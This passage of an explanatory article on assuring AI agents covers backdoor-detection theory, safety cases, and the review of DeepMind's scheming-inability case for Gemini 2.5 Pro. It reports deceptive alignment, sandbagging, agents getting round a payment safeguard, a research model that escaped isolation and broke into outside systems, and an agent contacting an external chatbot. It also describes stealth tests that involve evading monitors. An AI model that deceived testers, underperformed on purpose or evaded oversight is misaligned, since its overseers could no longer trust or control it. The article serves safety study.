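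Language models cannot yet write such rules reliably. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only about 25% to 34% of the models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. The survey also finds that runtime monitors' guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences, which matters for order splitting because every individual step is permitted. The study in which agents found ways round a transaction safeguard illustrates the danger of an incomplete rule, but Dantas and colleagues caution that no one has replicated it.

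Even a complete rule guarantees only that a manager signed. If the agent writes the summary that the manager reads, it may obtain a genuine signature for a bad purchase. The payment program also cannot make the agent do its job, and an agent that leaves urgent invoices unpaid breaks no approval rule. For some other actions, no one can write a usable rule. For example, any program that screens emails to customers may be unable to tell a misleading email from an honest one.

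### Comparing each response with normal behaviour

When nobody can write a rule, a defender might learn what the system normally does and stop any response that departs from it. The backdoor game of Christiano and colleagues shows when this works against an attacker who knows the defence. The defender has to judge only the input it is given, which makes rare triggers easier to handle, whereas rarity is the main obstacle for a tester who searches for triggers at random.

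Suppose the attacker has altered the function on at most a fraction ε of inputs. Each prediction in the defender's majority vote uses about 1/(5ε) random examples, so each sample has at least an 80% chance of containing no altered input. A smaller ε allows larger samples and therefore better predictions.

If the class of functions has VC dimension d and the backdoor affects a fraction ε of inputs, the proof implies that the defender is wrong with probability at most about 15dε. For d = 100 and a backdoor on one input in a million, this is 0.15%. For d = 1 billion, a plausible order of magnitude for a large neural network, the bound is better than a coin toss only if the backdoor affects fewer than one input in 30 billion. The general method also takes exponential time, although an efficient version exists for any class that is efficiently PAC learnable.

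The converse fails, since defence can be possible where learning is not. Christiano and colleagues show this with an artificial class of random functions. They also describe a defence for decision trees that needs no examples. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and gives its answer at an endpoint called a leaf. The defender counts the questions on the way to the leaf and raises an alarm if there are too many.

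With trees of at most 1,000 leaves, inputs drawn uniformly, and an alarm above 20 questions, false alarms are rare, because each leaf that deep receives less than one input in a million and all of them together receive less than 0.1%. If the attacker has altered fewer than one input in 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion), the trigger must take more than 20 questions to reach its leaf in either the original or the altered tree. Otherwise, the two trees would disagree on every input that gives the same answers to those 40 or fewer questions, which is at least one input in 2⁴⁰ and more than the attacker altered. A random trigger rarely has a long path in the original tree, so it almost always has one in the altered tree, and the defender notices.

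This argument depends on the trigger being random. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for *deceptive alignment*, in which an AI system learns to cooperate only when it sees signs of training. They identify the random trigger as the flaw in the analogy, because a deceptive system's trigger arises from the training data and the structure of the model rather than at random. Version D's cue, the absence of any sign of a test, arises in the same way.

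Christiano and colleagues also find defences based on learning unsatisfying here, because a similar learning process would have produced the deception. A defender who trained a new model to predict the normal response might get a model with the same hidden condition. A defence like the one for decision trees, which examines how the system arrived at its output, might do better if it could detect the mechanism the system uses to conclude that it is in training. They acknowledge that few such defences exist. These defences also require access to the system's internals, unlike the voting method.

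In the paper's impossibility proof for general circuits of moderate size, the attacker hides the trigger by scrambling the circuit's code. A defender who had the secret key the attacker used to build the circuit could find the trigger easily. The developer of an AI system is in a somewhat similar position, because it has the training data and a record of the whole training process. Christiano and colleagues suggest studying whether such information makes defence feasible. A company that rents the finished agent usually has neither the data nor the record.

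## Safety cases built on behavioural evidence

A company that rents its purchasing agent will usually have to judge whether the agent is safe enough from some test results, a rule at its bank, a contract with the provider and a number of assumptions, because a single guarantee will rarely settle the question. A safety case shows how these support a conclusion, and what would no longer be supported if one of them turned out to be wrong.

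According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and carmakers and health services later adopted them. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that AI companies write safety cases too, and that governments consider using them to judge whether companies comply with future regulation.

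### How a formal result enters a case

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. An argument connects evidence to a claim, or several smaller claims to a larger one. Its *warrant* is the reason the connection holds. A *defeater* is a specific doubt that would invalidate one of these steps if it were correct. It can be a reason to think that a claim is false, or a reason to think that the evidence doesn't support the claim, whether or not the claim is true.

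It is easy to leave out of a safety case the arguments that connect its evidence to its claims. Feakins and colleagues criticise a template that places evidence directly under the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, without explaining why the evidence would show this. The certainty of a model-checking result makes the same omission easy, but the result is certain only about a formal model, and the safety case needs a claim about an agent. The *side conditions* of the result are the assumptions that link the two. *Verification of the learned model*, the guidance on machine-learning components from York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, notes that all verification approaches face this difficulty, since somebody has to specify the assumptions about the environment and then verify them too.

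Here is a short case for the purchasing agent:

- Top claim: Over the next quarter, the expected loss from unapproved payments is at most $6,250, which the company is willing to bear.
- Claim 1: The agent pays without approval on at most 0.1% of requests.
- Claim 2: The bank rejects any payment by the agent above $500.
- Claim 3: The company will receive at most 12,500 requests.

Multiplying the three figures gives 12.5 unapproved payments of at most $500 each. The argument depends on each request leading to no more than one payment, which is not true of an agent that splits orders. If every bad request led to ten payments, the expected loss would be $62,500, even though all three claims would still be true.

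Claim 1 rests on model checking. The testers learned a state diagram, the model checker found no path in it to an unapproved payment, and the diagram correctly predicted the agent's responses to 4,400 random test sequences. By the result of Mayr and colleagues, this supports a violation rate of at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence, on the distribution that the sequences came from. To get from there to Claim 1, the company needs at least five side conditions:

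| Side condition | Defeater | What could answer it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Approved" means the same in the diagram as in the company's rules | The agent gets approval for $50 and pays $500 | Include the approved amount in the abstraction |
| The tests come from the same mix as next quarter's requests | No test request came from a supplier (version C) | Draw the tests from live requests |
| The tested version stays in use | The provider updates the agent (version B) | Notice of changes, and new tests after each one |
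| The agent responds in use as it did in tests | It recognises the test server (version D) | Random inspection of real payments |
| The testers' records are correct | The agent's log omits a payment | Use the bank's records |

Randomly inspecting last quarter's payments would address most of these defeaters at once, but it would not cover a later update or a change in the mix. It would also support Claim 1 without any diagram, but it comes too late if a single failure would be a disaster.

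### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Developers of the most capable models worry about such failures, and one response is to argue that a model lacks the ability to cause them. Google DeepMind published such a case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, its leading model at the time, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025). The case concerns *scheming*, or covertly pursuing aims that conflict with the developer's intentions.

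The argument's first premise is that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm. One is stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, since ordinary oversight has historically stopped everyone else from sabotaging their employer. The other is at least basic *situational awareness*, which includes knowing facts about its own deployment and using them to get things done. The second premise is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. If both premises are true, the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, and DeepMind doesn't have to show that the model is aligned, which is harder.

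The first part relies on published research and on DeepMind's own reasoning about threats. The second relies on sixteen behavioural evaluations, five for stealth and eleven for situational awareness. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes these evaluations. In one stealth test, the model has to find an opportunity for subversion, carry it out and remove the traces. In another, it has to phrase prohibited content so that an active monitor misses it. The model can complete most of the situational-awareness tasks only if it realises that it must change a configuration file.

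Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on both of these stealth tests and couldn't reliably complete the situational-awareness tasks. A test of "decision sabotage" gave the safety case less support, because current models swayed human decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time. DeepMind concluded that the model was "almost certainly incapable" of severe harm through scheming, and expected the case to hold for immediate successors within four months.

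### What the external reviewers found

Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind and worked mainly from published documents. They praised the company for setting out its argument explicitly, releasing its evaluations, and listing many of the possible defeaters itself.

The reviewers first struggled to establish what the case covered. The top-level claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the argument deals only with harm through scheming. DeepMind didn't define severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold of more than a billion dollars in losses, at least a hundred deaths or thousands of casualties. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has 185,000 employees,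 or whether the assured system included tools and long-term memory. A behavioural result for the bare language model may not apply to the same model with long-term memory and access to production code.

The evaluations also provided less evidence than their number suggests. Nine of the eleven situational-awareness tasks follow the configuration-file pattern, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. Of the five stealth evaluations, they found that two gave meaningful support and two were weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. For both abilities, they judged that the results moderately confirm the narrow claim that the model can't reliably do what the tests measure. They rated the support for the claim that matters, that the model lacks the ability in real deployments, as weak. (They gave no numerical odds, because the test results overlap and any such numbers would be highly subjective.)

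The reviewers challenged the first part of the argument by looking for severe harm that had required no stealth. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and may have cost the British economy alone more than two billion dollars. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, a single change to a powerful system got through ordinary controls.

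Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own billion-dollar threshold, so it is not quite the counterexample they need. Both cases were also accidents, while DeepMind's argument concerns deliberate sabotage. But CrowdStrike counts against the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. It also suggests that a saboteur would need much less than top human-level stealth, because a fault that can pass review when introduced by accident can also pass when introduced on purpose.

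The reviewers judged the case by the standards appropriate for a deployment decision, but they couldn't find out whether DeepMind had used it for one or had published it as exploratory research. If it was research, it matters less that many documents are missing, such as a list of hazards and a target for acceptable risk, but the problems with the evidence remain.

### Is the argument circular?

The reviewers also object that DeepMind assumes the very lack of ability it is trying to demonstrate. The objection concerns sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, and one can set it out in steps:

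1. Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on tests of stealth and situational awareness.
2. Bad results show a lack of ability only if the model was trying.
3. To hold back without anyone noticing, a model needs some situational awareness to recognise the test and some stealth to make its failure look genuine.
4. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks these abilities.
5. Therefore it was trying, and its bad results show that it lacks these abilities.

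The argument is circular because step 4 assumes the conclusion, but DeepMind did not write it in this form. It listed sandbagging as a possible defeater, and the reviewers found no argument for ruling it out. So the published case has a gap at step 2, and it becomes circular only if someone fills that gap with steps 3 and 4, which is the natural way to fill it.

The best reply is that abilities come in degrees. Holding back on a test without being detected takes some skill, but probably less than sabotaging a company does. If simpler tests showed that a model lacked even that skill, its failures on the harder tests would be genuine. The argument would no longer be circular, because it would start with a low level of ability and build up to a high one.

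For this to work, someone has to establish the low level first, and in DeepMind's tests it is very low. A model can deliberately fail a configuration-file task just by leaving the file unchanged, which creates no traces to cover up. The model could also deliberately underperform on the simpler tests, so the argument needs at least one test whose result doesn't depend on the model's effort.

Repeating a test helps a little, because a model that is hiding an ability has to hide it consistently. Suppose a model would solve a task half the time if it tried, and 300 independent runs produce no success. By the rule of three, its success rate under test is at most 1%, so it must be holding back in at least 98% of runs. A weak model might not manage this if the runs share no memory and vary in wording and setting, but it is much easier if they all follow one recognisable pattern.

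Experiments on sandbagging create a bigger problem for the reply. In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues showed that leading models could already do badly on selected tests when prompted to. Simpler tests would therefore probably have shown that a model of Gemini 2.5 Pro's generation *could* hold back. It remained uncertain whether the model would recognise these particular tests and choose to hold back without a prompt. A developer might have good reasons to think it would not, but those would be reasons to trust the model's aims, and the argument from inability was meant to make that trust unnecessary.

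So the reply can defend such a case for models too weak to underperform selectively, but probably not for Gemini 2.5 Pro or its successors. Because DeepMind has the weights, it could also have trained copies of the model to succeed at the tasks, or added noise to the weights, and checked whether hidden ability appeared. Neither method is conclusive, but both rely less on the model trying to succeed. The reviewers report that the case used no technique against sandbagging.

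### Failure rates too low to test

Testing can show only so much, even when the subject always tries its best. The reviewers point out that safety engineers typically have to show that systems that could cause severe harm have a failure probability of around one in a billion, and that no known method can do this through black-box testing alone. Failures this rare take too long to observe, and Butler and Finelli calculated a wait of 114 years for the first one.

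Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), using Bayesian reasoning. Suppose a system has run for t hours without failing, and the assessor had no particular view beforehand of how often it would fail. The probability that it runs for another T hours without failing is then about

t/(t + T).

After a year without failure, the chance of another such year is one half, and the chance of a billion hours without failure is about 1 in 114,000. An assessor who is much more confident than this must have reasons from outside the test.

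A full Bayesian calculation requires a prior probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can honestly supply. *Conservative Bayesian inference*, which Littlewood, Strigini, Bloomfield and others developed, lets assessors use such reasons with less detail. They make one or two statements that they can defend, then assume the least favourable prior that agrees with them.

Suppose the company has read the code of its payment program and is 90% sure that an unapproved payment is impossible. It then sees 3,000 requests without one. Let x be the probability that a faulty system would have passed those 3,000. The probability that the next 3,000 also pass is

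(0.9 + 0.1x²)/(0.9 + 0.1x).

The company doesn't know x, so it uses about 0.49, the value that gives the lowest result, which is 97.4%. Littlewood and Strigini's formula, which uses no prior knowledge of the code, gives 50%, so the code review has contributed a great deal.

For the next million requests, the same method gives 90.2%, barely more than the 90% the company started with. A clean record is informative about roughly as many future requests as it covers. Beyond that, the company depends almost entirely on what it knew from reading the code. The calculation also assumes that a faulty system fails at the same constant rate in tests and in use, so it doesn't help with version D.

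A developer could instead multiply several modest guarantees, but only if the safeguards fail independently. Three independent safeguards that each fail once in a thousand times would all fail together once in a billion. Butler and Finelli considered software written separately by several teams. They found that experiments cannot establish independence at such low failure rates, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to justify assuming it. The DeepMind reviewers also warn that if an AI model helps to write the monitors and logging systems that later oversee it, those safeguards are no longer independent of the model.

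An argument from inability avoids the need to measure a tiny failure rate, because a model that cannot sabotage its developer will not do so even in a billion attempts. But the evidence for inability comes from a small number of tasks, so the argument still depends on how well those tasks represent everything the model might do.

### Two proposals from 2026

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering, think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without the practice it refers to. In established industries, engineers start the case at the beginning of development and keep revising it until the system goes out of service. In AI, researchers have mostly written arguments that a finished model is safe to release because tests revealed no dangerous behaviour. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their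 development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

They propose that developers first identify the hazards, assess and control the risk of each, and record the level of risk they accept. The safety case should then draw on decisions made during this process, such as changing the training data to limit a model's knowledge of chemical and biological weapons. They illustrate this with an argument about such weapons and about deceptive alignment. Without this work, they warn, a safety case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what its authors already believe. In a related criticism, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt says he thinks that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

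The comparison with aircraft is limited because an engineer can calculate how thickening a wing spar will affect the wing's strength, whereas a developer who removes documents from the training data has to test the model to find out how its behaviour changes. Evidence from the development process would still help with some of the defeaters in this section. For instance, a record of every training run could show whether anything rewarded the model for behaving differently in tests. Such evidence would make a safety case less dependent on behavioural evidence but would not replace it.

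The other proposal concerns the people who read the case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, argue that a good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system, because nobody could write one otherwise. A good case no longer shows this when people work under time pressure and AI can generate a coherent document that no one has thought through. They suggest two additions. An "Understanding Basis" explains why the safety argument is coherent, how it is grounded in fact, and which of its simplifications are true enough for the decision. In a "Personal Understanding Statement", the decision-maker claims to understand the case well enough, supports that claim by explaining, predicting and challenging parts of the case, and lists what they do not understand.

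Looking for simplifications would be especially useful with behavioural models, because they contain many. For example, a Markov chain that ignores the sender is accurate enough for estimating the purchasing agent's average failure rate, but not for stopping a supplier's request. A manager who could explain this difference would be less likely to misuse a certificate.

Barrett and colleagues tried their method on an invented robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, with DeepMind's case as one component. Working through this example led them to change the system and the decision as well as the argument. They also devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding but have not yet given them to anyone, so it is unclear whether the tests can distinguish real understanding from a well-rehearsed answer.

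### How companies use safety cases now

Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and Britain's AI Security Institute has published safety case sketches and templates. OpenAI went further in September 2026, writing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning. This partly addresses the criticism that AI safety cases begin only when a model is finished. OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model acted against its developers' intentions.

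In November, OpenAI described a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) details the procedure. Each review evaluates both the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

The kind of evidence changes from stage to stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Once staff use a model for real work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, so OpenAI relies less on isolation and more on alignment tests, automatic filters and monitoring. Public release brings far more users, and OpenAI adds investigations after the fact. The company therefore relies more on behavioural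 tests as the model gains more opportunity to do harm, and a model like version D would be most dangerous at those later stages. Some of OpenAI's tests replay records of its staff's real programming sessions. This should make them harder to recognise as tests than invented tasks would be, although a replay can still differ from a live session in ways a model might notice.

Two incidents in 2026 show why OpenAI does not rely on any one layer. In July, a research model escaped its isolation during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. On 20 September, an agent in training used a misconfigured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job kept running for another two and a half hours. In a safety case, a claim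 that monitoring will stop a misbehaving model would have to allow for that delay. OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, which shortens the shutdown but not the time people need to decide on it.

OpenAI has also met the defeater that tests do not represent use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an OpenAI model for long-running tasks that was released to a limited group of staff and then failed in ways the existing evaluations had not captured. The company paused access, built new evaluations from these failures, and added monitoring of whole runs before it let staff use the model again. This is how a living safety case should respond to a defeater. However, the company had drawn a broader conclusion from the earlier evaluations than they supported, and it found this out only because the first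 users were its own employees.

Internal use carries its own risks, and company rules only partly cover it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which follows Californian and European law, applies to the company's released models. It covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight.

Outside reviewers are slowly getting better access. DeepMind's reviewers had to reconstruct much of the system from public papers, and they recommend that developers give trusted reviewers access to logs, monitors and, where possible, the model itself. The evaluation organisation METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models. The four organisations now working on site at OpenAI examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring, under OpenAI protocols that also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.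 Such assessors can check several side conditions that readers of a published case cannot, including whether the version in use is the one the developer tested.
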